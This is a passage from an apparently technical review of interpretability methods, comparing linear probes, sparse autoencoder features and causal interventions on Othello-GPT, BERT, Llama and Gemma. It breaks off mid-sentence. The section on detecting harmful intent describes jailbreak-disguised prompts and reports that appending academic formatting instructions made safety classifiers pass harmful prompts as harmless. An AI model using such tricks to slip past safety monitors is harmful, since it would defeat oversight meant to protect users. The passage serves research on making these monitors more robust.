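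Coverage can also exceed reconstruction. For the chess property "the player to move can give check", coverage was 0.54 but reconstruction was only 0.27, because few features reached 95% precision. Even the 0.54 means little, since an SAE trained on a random network scored 0.52. Linear probes also had trouble with some chess concepts, with an F1 of only 0.68 for forks and 0.67 for pins, and the SAEs did worse on both. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the model does not represent these concepts linearly. They leave open whether it represents them at all, which is sensible after the dispute about colours.

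How much of the board a dictionary contains also depends on its type. Cao and colleagues compared eight kinds of SAE on Othello-GPT, matched to have roughly 180 to 260 active features per activation. Their reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. A researcher using the worst one might conclude that the model barely tracks the board, even though a linear probe on the same layer was 99.4% accurate.

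The dictionary results support the turn-relative description in the original dispute. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretable features usually track properties relative to the player about to move. One chess feature was active for a knight on e2 when black was about to move and for a knight on e7 when white was. For the player about to move, both are an opponent's knight one row in front of the opponent's back row, a similarity that an absolute description of the board doesn't capture.

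Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) viewed SAEs more favourably in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*. They judged SAE features to be more robust and better separated than what linear probes find, which they thought were mainly properties useful for classification. Their evidence is largely maps of the board. The SAE maps show how often each tile appears among the 50 best features across ten training runs, counting only features with an AUROC above 0.7. They have clear patterns, with corners and edges prominent in the first layer and central tiles in later ones. The linear probe maps show how many MLP neurons point in a similar direction to the probe for each tile, and they look more diffuse.

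The SAE maps count classifiers of tiles, while the probe maps count neurons that resemble a classifier, so a clearer pattern in one doesn't make its method more informative. An AUROC of 0.7 is also a low threshold compared with a probe that is right about 99% of the time. Du and colleagues did not intervene on any features, so their results cannot show which ones the model uses.

Du and colleagues also looked for features that detect stable discs, which the opponent can never flip again. The two best features in the second layer had AUROCs of about 0.95, but both scores are for corner tiles, where a disc is always stable. A feature that only detects an occupied corner would score just as well. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the features may reflect simpler properties such as edges and corners. The features also varied between training runs.

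There is better evidence that SAEs can be useful for a different task. Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal moves without labels by measuring the distance between activations at consecutive moves. Their detector flags a move if the distances after it are unusually short compared with those before it. It had an AUROC of about 0.68 on ordinary activations and about 0.75 on the features of the best SAE. A supervised linear probe for legality reached 0.94, although in a somewhat different test. An SAE can thus improve an unsupervised method, even if a probe is still better for detecting a property that researchers can label.

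### Whether the probe directions are the model's own units

A linear probe for the whole board has 64 × 3 = 192 directions, one for each combination of a tile and a state. Two later studies suggest that other units describe how the model stores the board just as well.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that treats tiles and states as separate ingredients. Each tile has a learned vector r, each of the three states has a learned vector f, and a linear map turns the activation into a matrix B. The score for a tile being in a given state is

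score = rᵀBf

With 52 numbers per tile vector and 2 per state vector, the new probe was 99% accurate and used only 57.5% of the linear probe's parameters. Compressing the linear probe to the same size reduced its accuracy to 85%, so the new probe's higher accuracy at that size comes from the way tiles and states combine. Edits based on the new probe left almost no errors.

The tile vectors partly reproduce the layout of the board. About 60% of each tile's nearest neighbours among the vectors are also its neighbours on the board, a much higher share than in two control probes, one trained without Othello-GPT's activations and the other on random boards. Lee and colleagues could also recover the linear probe's directions almost exactly from the new probe. They conclude that the linear directions may be projections of a richer structure, but do not claim that the model combines tiles and states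 in this way. Both probes decode the board and support successful edits, so neither decoding nor editing can establish which description matches the model's own units.

An edit can succeed even with a probe trained on a different game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on pairs of games with the same board but different rules. In one variant, a move deletes the trapped discs instead of flipping them. They trained a separate board probe for each game, then edited the board in one game with the other game's probe. This worked nearly as well as using the matching probe, even though the probe directions for classic Othello and the deletion game had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67.

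With a similarity of 0.67, a step along one direction also moves the activation 67% as far along the other, which makes this result less surprising. Chawla and colleagues also applied their edits at all eight layers, and a strong push in roughly the right direction may be enough to change a tile. They interpret the result as evidence that the model shares one board representation between the games, which is plausible. But the result also means that an edit can work even if its direction isn't exactly the one the model uses.

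### How far the model relies on the board

The edits show that the model's representation of the board influences its moves, but the model may also have other ways to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 tiles correctly with the earliest at which the model's top predictions were all legal. If the model always derived its moves from its representation of the board, the probes should succeed first. From about the middle of the game, however, the predictions sometimes became legal at an earlier layer, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern remained when the probes had to read only 90% of the tiles correctly, or only the tiles that make the legal moves legal.

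The model still uses the board late in the game, even though a shortcut that ignores most of it could work then, because few tiles are empty and many of those are legal moves. In 1,000 positions from the second half of the game, edits reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model contains several circuits for legal moves, or that it makes a rough prediction in early layers and refines it later with the board.

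Experiments on individual neurons also indicate that the board representation is only part of the mechanism. Singh, Wen and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activation with a small decision tree in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). The tree's inputs were the turn-relative state of every tile, the latest move and the discs it had flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 MLP neurons. A typical rule might be that a neuron is active if C0 is empty, D1 is "yours" and E2 is "mine", which makes C0 a legal move along a diagonal.

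Singh and colleagues then ablated the neurons that matched one such pattern. The probability of the move fell by 5.7 percentage points on average when that pattern made it legal, and by 3.1 points when a different pattern did. The neurons therefore have only part of the specific effect that their rules predict. More than half of the neurons in the layer don't fit a simple rule, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the model has other mechanisms for predicting moves.

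When Cao and colleagues had the model generate 1,000 complete games by sampling from its predictions, 115 of them contained at least one illegal move. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate, which counts only the top prediction at each step. Sampling occasionally picks an unlikely move, and each game has dozens of moves where this can happen.

How well a probe recovers the board also depends on the model's training data. All the evidence for the linear board described here comes from models trained on synthetic games. Li and colleagues also trained a model on about 112,000 championship games, and its top prediction was an illegal move 5.2% of the time. Their best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of tiles for this model, compared with 1.7% for the model trained on synthetic games.

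According to Cao and colleagues' summary of work by Vafa and colleagues, a model trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones makes it produce mostly invalid games. A model trained on synthetic games does not have this problem. Cao and colleagues conclude that a model can produce legal moves and yield accurate board probes even when it is probably memorising statistics of its training sequences. Researchers who want to know whether a model represents the board consistently therefore also need to compare its predictions after different move orders that reach the same position.

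## Information a probe can read but the model does not use

In the Othello experiments, adding a probe's direction to the activations changed the model's moves as expected. In other models, editing along an accurate probe's direction often barely affects the output. The model may not use the property at all, or it may use a different direction from the one the probe found.

### Control tasks and amnesic probing

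In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was given one of 45 tags at random, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising words. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

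A control task can't show whether the model uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing the information. They trained a linear probe on activations from BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, and deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then checked whether BERT could still predict words, which it originally did with about 94% accuracy. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

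| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions deleted | BERT's accuracy afterwards | BERT's accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (detailed) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

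The probe easily detected where phrases start, but deleting this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using it in earlier layers. The result is less clear when the word to be predicted is hidden from BERT, as it was during training. Deleting the information then lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while random deletion lowered it to 57.5%.

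The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret for a different reason. BERT's activations have only 768 entries, so deleting any 738 directions ruins its predictions.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a cleaner example from tiny models trained on bracket sequences. Probes could decode how deeply the brackets were nested, but ablating the probes' directions had almost no effect. Blocking attention to the most recent bracket that was still open made performance collapse.

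### Why least squares favours directions that barely vary

In the toy model with coordinates u and v, least squares did not use u, which determined the output, and relied on v, which hardly varied. Emneby and colleagues show that regression probes generally tend to do this.

Their derivation describes activations by their principal directions, which are perpendicular axes chosen so that the coordinates along them are uncorrelated. Let z be the coordinate along one of these directions and f the property to predict, both with their averages subtracted. Ridge regression minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the problem splits into a separate one for each direction. With n examples, the weight w of a direction minimises

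Σ(wz − f)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = Σzf / (Σz² + λ) = covariance of z and f / (variance of z + λ/n)

Without a penalty, a direction with very little variance can get a large weight even if its covariance with the property is tiny. Chance alone produces some covariance. For a direction unrelated to f, the typical least-squares weight is

SD(f) / (SD(z) × √n)

Without a penalty, a direction's weight w grows without limit as the direction's standard deviation, SD(z), approaches zero. With a penalty, the denominator of w can't fall below λ/n, so the weight shrinks towards zero instead.

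Suppose that f has a variance of 1 and the activation has two principal directions:

| Direction | Variance | Covariance with f | Weight without a penalty | Weight with λ/n = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-variance | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.244 |
| Low-variance | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.010 |

Without a penalty, the probe points almost exactly along the low-variance direction. Adding the penalty turns the probe by 86 degrees but only reduces the share of the variance in f that the probe explains from 26% to 25%. Two probes can therefore be almost equally accurate while pointing in nearly perpendicular directions.

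### Distributed alignment search as a causal reference

Editing along a probe's direction may have no effect because no single direction at that layer would work. Emneby and colleagues therefore compared their probes with distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a direction by optimising the effect of interventions.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces distributed alignment search (DAS) with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. The network rotates the pair (x₁, x₂) by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, adds them, and outputs "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8.

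Suppose the input is (0, 1), and a researcher copies in the first hidden value from a run on (1, 1). If that value alone represented x₁, the answer would become "true". But the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer remains "false". If the researcher instead rotates the hidden values back by 20 degrees, copies in the first coordinate, and then restores the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the answer becomes "true", because the network represents x₁ as a combination of both hidden values.

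In a real network, the right rotation is unknown, so DAS learns it by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. It swaps coordinates between pairs of inputs, compares each output with the one the hypothesis predicts, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference. If swapping along the learned direction produces the predicted outputs, the probe missed a usable direction.

DAS is an imperfect reference because, with enough dimensions to search, it can find a direction that produces the desired outputs in a network that has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues also applied it to untrained networks that performed at chance. It failed on small ones, but its success rate rose as the hidden layer became much larger than the input.

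### Results from two models

Emneby and colleagues first tested a small transformer trained on symbols from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states, three in this case, and emits symbols that depend on the state. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, the transformer has to track the probability of each state. Researchers can calculate these probabilities exactly, so they know what the transformer should output after any edit to the probabilities.

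The second model is Llama-2-7B, with the birth-year swaps described earlier. For both models, the intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the output after the edit and the output the edit should have produced.

| Model | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction(s) | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | Least squares | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 0.0000000116 | 89.8° |
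| | Ridge | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

Least squares predicted birth year best in both models, but edits along the directions it found had almost no effect. In Llama, the best direction for editing, found by DAS, predicted birth year poorly. Its probe loss was 0.689 on birth years scaled to have a variance of 1, so it explains only about 31% of the variance.

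DAS is expected to do well on the intervention loss because it minimises that loss. Its agreement with ridge regression is more informative, because each ridge probe was fitted only to predict the property. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space are almost always close to perpendicular, so an angle of 26 degrees is small. Ridge regression also does not simply favour high-variance directions. In Llama, the ridge probe put little weight on the top principal direction, whose variance of 25,570 is about 6,700 times the variance along the probe's own direction.

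### How far the result can be trusted

Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by its intervention loss, so 7.1 is the best result from about a dozen candidates and is probably somewhat optimistic. Choosing the penalty by training accuracy would always give zero. Edits along the ridge direction also removed only about half of the error.

The results in the table come from the same data the probes were fitted to. In a separate test on Llama, Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes to 80% of the people and tested them on the rest. The least-squares probe's loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28, so least squares predicted worse on new people. Much of the apparent conflict in Llama was overfitting, which an ordinary accuracy check would have detected.

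The hidden Markov model provides better evidence that a probe can generalise and still miss what the network uses. The least-squares probe had a loss of 0.00043 on new sequences, compared with 0.0049 for the ridge probe, but edits along the least-squares probe's directions still had no effect. However, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounts for 91.5% of that probe's squared weight, and a variance that small could be rounding error. Emneby and colleagues leave open where the covariance along such directions comes from, and it would be worth refitting the probe without those directions.

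In Llama, a swap moves the activation only as far as two people naturally differ along the chosen direction, typically about 0.2 for least squares and 2.8 for ridge. The null result therefore shows only that natural variation along the least-squares direction doesn't affect the predicted decade, and a larger edit might still change it.

### Probes for true and false statements

The evidence from Llama concerns one numerical property, but most probes are classifiers. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared several probes that classify statements as true or false, including logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, and what they call a mass-mean probe. The mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. With two classes, each coordinate's covariance with the label is proportional to this difference, so ridge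 regression approaches the mass-mean direction as its penalty grows.

Marks and Tegmark trained both probes on statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", then asked Llama-2 models to label statements about Spanish words as true or false. They added each probe's direction to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. A score of 0 means the edit had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model treated false statements like true ones, or true statements like false ones.

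| Model | Probe | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Llama-2-13B | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-70B | Logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Llama-2-70B | Mass-mean | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The two probes were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements, but the mass-mean direction had a much larger effect in the 13B model. This difference mostly disappeared in the 70B model. *MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for such experiments, closely reproduced the strongest mass-mean results, with scores of 0.88 and 0.98 compared to the original 0.85 and 0.97.

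Part of the gap may come from the size of the edits. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's direction so that adding it to the average activation for false statements gave the same probe output as the average activation for true ones. The mass-mean edit is the full difference between the two averages, while the logistic regression edit is only the part of that difference along the probe's direction, which is shorter unless the probe's direction matches that of the difference.

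Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made a fairer comparison by adjusting the edits so that each changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. They tested a range of directions between a discriminant, which is designed to separate the classes, and the difference between the class averages. For truthfulness and sentiment in three newer models, the best direction for editing was closer to the difference between averages than the best direction for probing was, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

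But other directions sometimes work better for edits than the difference between averages. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), the difference had the weakest causal effect of the probes compared. The most successful ones included TTPD, a truth probe that accounts for whether a statement is negated. The choice of direction may also matter little. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two directions for compassion in a Llama model, but only 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the classes overlapped more.

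Tiwari and colleagues found another sign that a probe's weights alone can be misleading. Ablating the 16 SAE features most closely aligned with a TTPD probe flipped 6.1% of the model's answers. When they selected features by activity as well as alignment, the figure rose to 17.6%. This fits the regression example, where a large weight on a direction that barely varies contributes little to the prediction.

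A direction may strongly affect the answers without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark also trained a mass-mean probe on nonfactual text to distinguish likely from unlikely final words. Its direction scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model, although probes trained on this text were poor at detecting truth in general. Among the Spanish statements, true ones tended to be likely (correlation 0.95).

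A probe can also read a property that an edit cannot supply. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model is about to answer correctly. None of the seven ways of turning this signal into an edit consistently improved the answers, although the tests were small. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests a reason: a correct answer requires a specific fact, while one direction may be enough to make a model refuse.

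### Whether an edit changes only what it should

An edit based on a probe may not fully change the property it targets, or it may damage other information. Canby, Davies and colleagues measured both problems in BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", in which BERT had to choose between "locks" and "lock". The edits were meant to change BERT's representation of whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural, without affecting the same information about "keys".

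Canby and colleagues judged the edits with separate probes, trained on other data. Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the probe's prediction for "boy" after the edit and the intended prediction. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the prediction for "keys", as a fraction of the largest possible change. Reliability combines the two:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

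They compared six methods in BERT's final layer, including these three:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets a new value using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets a new value using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the value using linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

Amnesic probing uses INLP to remove information, so INLP's low completeness suggests that a null result could mean some of the information remained. But the low score may also reflect a problem with the test. After a complete removal, the probe should give singular and plural equal probability. However, every English subject is singular or plural, so the probe never saw activations without grammatical number in training. AlterRep, which uses the same linear classifiers as INLP but sets the opposite value, had perfect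 completeness.

These scores depend on probes, so problems with the probes can affect them too. In the hidden Markov model, edits along the least-squares probe's directions changed the probe's prediction exactly as requested but not the transformer's output. Canby and colleagues also checked BERT's behaviour and found that more reliable edits generally changed its choice of verb more.

### Information that a linear probe misses

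Edits made with nonlinear probes were the most reliable in BERT's first nine layers, while edits made with AlterRep, a linear method, were the most reliable in the last three. This suggests that BERT represents grammatical number less linearly in its earlier layers, where a linear probe might miss information that the model later uses. Linear probes for colour in Othello failed for a similar reason. Colour was the product of two variables, each of which the model encoded linearly.

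*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes measuring how much accuracy improves when a small nonlinear network processes a layer's activation before the model's own output layer converts it into a prediction. A large improvement means the information is present but not in a form the output layer can use directly. According to the paper, steering the model by adding a fixed vector is unlikely to work at layers where the improvement is large.

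A probe can also miss information the model uses because it is trained to predict the wrong variable. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions changed the model's answer, even though linear probes could not accurately read the total from them. Probes could read the total from the activation that summarises the whole image, but patching that activation had no effect until the final layers. A plausible explanation is that each object's activation carries only that object's contribution to the count, and attention later combines these contributions into a total. A probe for the total would then fail at the objects' positions even though the model needs the information there to count.

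## Linear probes against dictionary features in detecting concepts

In tests on more than a hundred datasets, ordinary linear probes have mostly done better than classifiers restricted to a few dictionary features from a sparse autoencoder. The restriction seemed likely to help because a linear probe can use anything in an activation that predicts the label, including patterns that go with the label only in the training data. If each dictionary feature corresponds to one concept, a classifier limited to a few features should have less opportunity to pick up such patterns, and should keep working on unfamiliar inputs.

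### Harmful intent in user prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared linear probes with dictionary features on a safety task. Their classifiers had to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful, using layer 20 of the chat model Gemma 2 9B. The label depended only on the request, not on whether the model complied.

Smith and colleagues made the task harder by disguising some of the prompts. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Other prompts contained a harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as counting its words. The training set had 4,046 prompts. Another 3,850 prompts were out of distribution, meaning they differed systematically from the training set. They came from other datasets, included harmless prompts that sound toxic,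 and used jailbreaks and innocent requests that did not occur in training.

A linear probe on the full activation had an AUROC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts, so it scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99.9% of the time.

Probes on a single SAE feature did worse and didn't fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 features fitted it almost perfectly and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse than the linear probe out of distribution. Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, but further training on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

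The limit on the number of features cannot be the whole explanation. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, which combines all active features. On new in-distribution prompts, this probe's AUROC was only 0.0018 lower than that of a probe on the original activation. Out of distribution, it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the SAE that had received extra training. The 0.048 drop means the probe ranks about 5% of harmful-harmless pairs in the wrong order, instead of about 0.1%.

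### Why the researchers had expected the opposite

Smith and colleagues distinguish between noise, which is specific to the training examples; spurious correlations, which hold for all data of the same kind but fail elsewhere; and true signal, which holds everywhere. Both types of probe did well on new prompts of the same kind as the training data, so neither had simply learned noise. The difference in their performance out of distribution must therefore come from how much each relied on spurious correlations.

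They had assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the SAE has a feature or a small cluster of features for each. A sparse probe would then find the right features and ignore the rest. They offer four explanations for why this didn't happen:

1. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help.
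2. It may be one, but the SAE's features may capture those concepts imprecisely.
3. Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary.
4. The dictionary may represent spurious patterns just as well as the true signal, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the signal.

Better training could fix imprecise or missing features, and people could remove spurious features by hand. The problem is more fundamental if harmful intent is not a simple function of the model's concepts. Smith and colleagues guess that several of these explanations apply. The test on reconstructions is evidence for missing directions in particular, because a probe on a complete reconstruction should have done as well as one on the original activation.

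### A test on 113 datasets

One task cannot show how often SAE features help. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on the front page. Its evidence is not fully independent of the DeepMind study, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

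To build an SAE probe, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five methods applied to ordinary activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

Their main test asks whether a researcher who already has these five methods would gain from adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the candidates:

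gain = AUROC(best of baselines and SAE probes) − AUROC(best of baselines)

This prevents subtle cherry-picking. With many SAEs to choose from, the one that does best on the test data may do so by chance.

When training data were plentiful and balanced, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, because a linear probe needs little help under such conditions. They therefore tried four more difficult settings:

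- **Scarce data**, with as few as two training examples.
- **Unbalanced classes**, with between 5% and 95% positive examples.
- **Noisy labels**, with up to half of the training labels flipped.
- **Shifted data**, where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance in language.

SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of the settings tested. For noisy labels and shifted data, the validation examples do not resemble the test examples, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe often did worse on shifted data.

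In one of the shifted tasks, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French ones. It was not active on the French translation at all. Someone who saw only English examples might have labelled the feature "living rooms", although it tracks an English phrase. This matches DeepMind's second explanation, that the feature is imprecise.

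The paper reversed the more favourable view that its lead authors, Kantamneni and Engels, had published a few months earlier in a post based on about 60 datasets. In that post, SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time across datasets and training-set sizes, seemed resistant to wrong labels, and looked like a useful addition to a researcher's toolkit. These advantages disappeared with the larger collection of datasets, the stricter selection procedure and better baselines.

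### Max-pooling and the strength of the baseline

An earlier Anthropic study, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024), reported preliminary work on detecting prompts related to bioweapons. Its SAE-based classifiers used max-pooling, which records the highest strength each feature reaches anywhere in the prompt. On synthetic prompts, they matched or slightly outperformed classifiers based on ordinary activations, but they did slightly worse on human-written prompts.

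The advantage was largest for prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as base64, which writes data as letters and digits. On these prompts, the SAE-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier using ordinary activations. The "living room" feature, by contrast, failed in French. Bricken and colleagues had included a large share of biology text in the SAE's training data, which generally improved its performance on the task, so its features may have suited the task better than those of a general-purpose SAE.

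Kantamneni and colleagues think the baseline was too weak. Bricken and colleagues had also applied max-pooling to ordinary activations, taking the maximum of each entry separately across tokens. But concepts generally lie along directions that combine many entries, and the separate maxima don't determine how far any token extends along such a direction. Suppose a prompt has two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a concept's score is the first entry minus the second. The first token scores 1, so the concept is present, but max-pooling gives (1, 1), which scores 0.

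They built a better baseline, a probe with two learned vectors. The vector v scores each token, and q determines how much weight each token gets:

score = Σₜ aₜ(v·xₜ), with a = softmax(q·x₁, q·x₂, …)

This lets a linear readout concentrate on the relevant part of a prompt. It more than halved the share of datasets on which SAE probes won:

| SAE probes | Baselines | SAE probes win |
|---|---|---|
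| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or weighted over all tokens | 8.7% |

Much of the apparent advantage of features therefore came from using the whole prompt. Smith and colleagues gained little from max-pooling when detecting harmful intent, perhaps because the model had already gathered the relevant information at the token that ends the user's message.

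In the Anthropic study, Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the residual x − x̂, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It did about as well as classifiers based on the features or on the full activation. They suggest that this is because the sparsity penalty reduces every activation strength, which leaves a little of each feature's direction in the residual. The same reduction occurred in the toy model with u and v, where an item's strength was λ/2 too low. Decoding a concept from the residual therefore doesn't show that the SAE has lost it, since the dictionary may still have a good feature for it.

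### Finding faults in a dataset

SAE features were more useful for finding out what a classifier had learned. When Smith and colleagues looked at the features that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts, one seemed to detect question marks. All the harmful prompts were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing SAEs with linear probes. The correction probably helped the linear probe too, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut, so the results somewhat understate the value of SAEs.

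Bricken and colleagues found a feature that was active on formatting instructions for academic texts, such as a request for 2,000 words with research quotes. Their SAE-based classifier used this feature as evidence that a prompt was harmless. They wrote three such instructions and appended each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the SAE-based classifier and the one based on ordinary activations classified almost all of the resulting 900 prompts as harmless. For comparison, they also looked for weaknesses by examining the individual activation entries with the largest weights, but the phrases they found this way, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", had far less effect.

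Individual dictionary features are again a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, although it was mainly active on punctuation. In that dataset, the AI's texts were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. They later found the same pattern without a sparse autoencoder, by running an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text, where punctuation scored highest. But an ordinary probe gives only one ranking of tokens, so it could miss a second or third spurious pattern that a list of features would reveal.

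Another of their features was active on ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On the apparently mislabelled sentences, the feature was right considerably more often than logistic regression. However, the two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the feature must have made more mistakes than logistic regression on the correctly labelled ones. Logistic regression also identified many of the suspicious labels.

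### Whether a failed sparse probe counts against the dictionary

Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, objected to how Smith and colleagues interpreted their experiments. He argued that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, probes on a few of its features might not generalise better than ordinary probes. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts from a sensible vocabulary, not whether SAEs work as intended.

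Marks would consider the test fairer if people used their understanding of the features to choose which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, but had a language model, rather than people, rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC on two shifted datasets by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

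Marks was responding to Nanda's remark that a complete and crisp decomposition should have worked better. Nanda replied that harmful intent is the kind of concept people want to detect, and that linear probes can detect it while SAEs fall well short. He counts this against SAEs as a practical tool, whether the model has no such concept or the SAE failed to isolate it. He added that probing was only one reason his team gave SAE research a lower priority. Other researchers had also obtained negative results on tasks such as removing knowledge from a model, and problems such as feature absorption had accumulated.

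Marks is right that a correct dictionary could still produce poor sparse probes. His objection is weaker against the test on reconstructions, where the probe could use every feature and still lost 0.048. Nanda's argument is mainly about usefulness, which can be judged without deciding whether the SAE or the concept is at fault.

The labels also complicate the comparison because they follow the benchmark's definition of harmful intent. The model may use a slightly different concept, and an SAE that isolated the model's concept would score poorly on the benchmark. Another participant in the discussion proposed avoiding this problem by testing how well each method predicts what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt.

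### Dictionaries tested on features known in advance

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers can generate artificial activations from directions they have chosen and check whether an SAE finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them, with varying strengths, to make each activation. They gave their SAEs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

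When some directions occurred much more often than others, as seems true in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most frequent directions.

The frequencies explain how a dictionary can miss so much and still reconstruct fairly well. A direction contributes to the variance roughly in proportion to how often it occurs. Korznikov and colleagues spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 320,000. The most frequent fraction s of the directions then accounts for about

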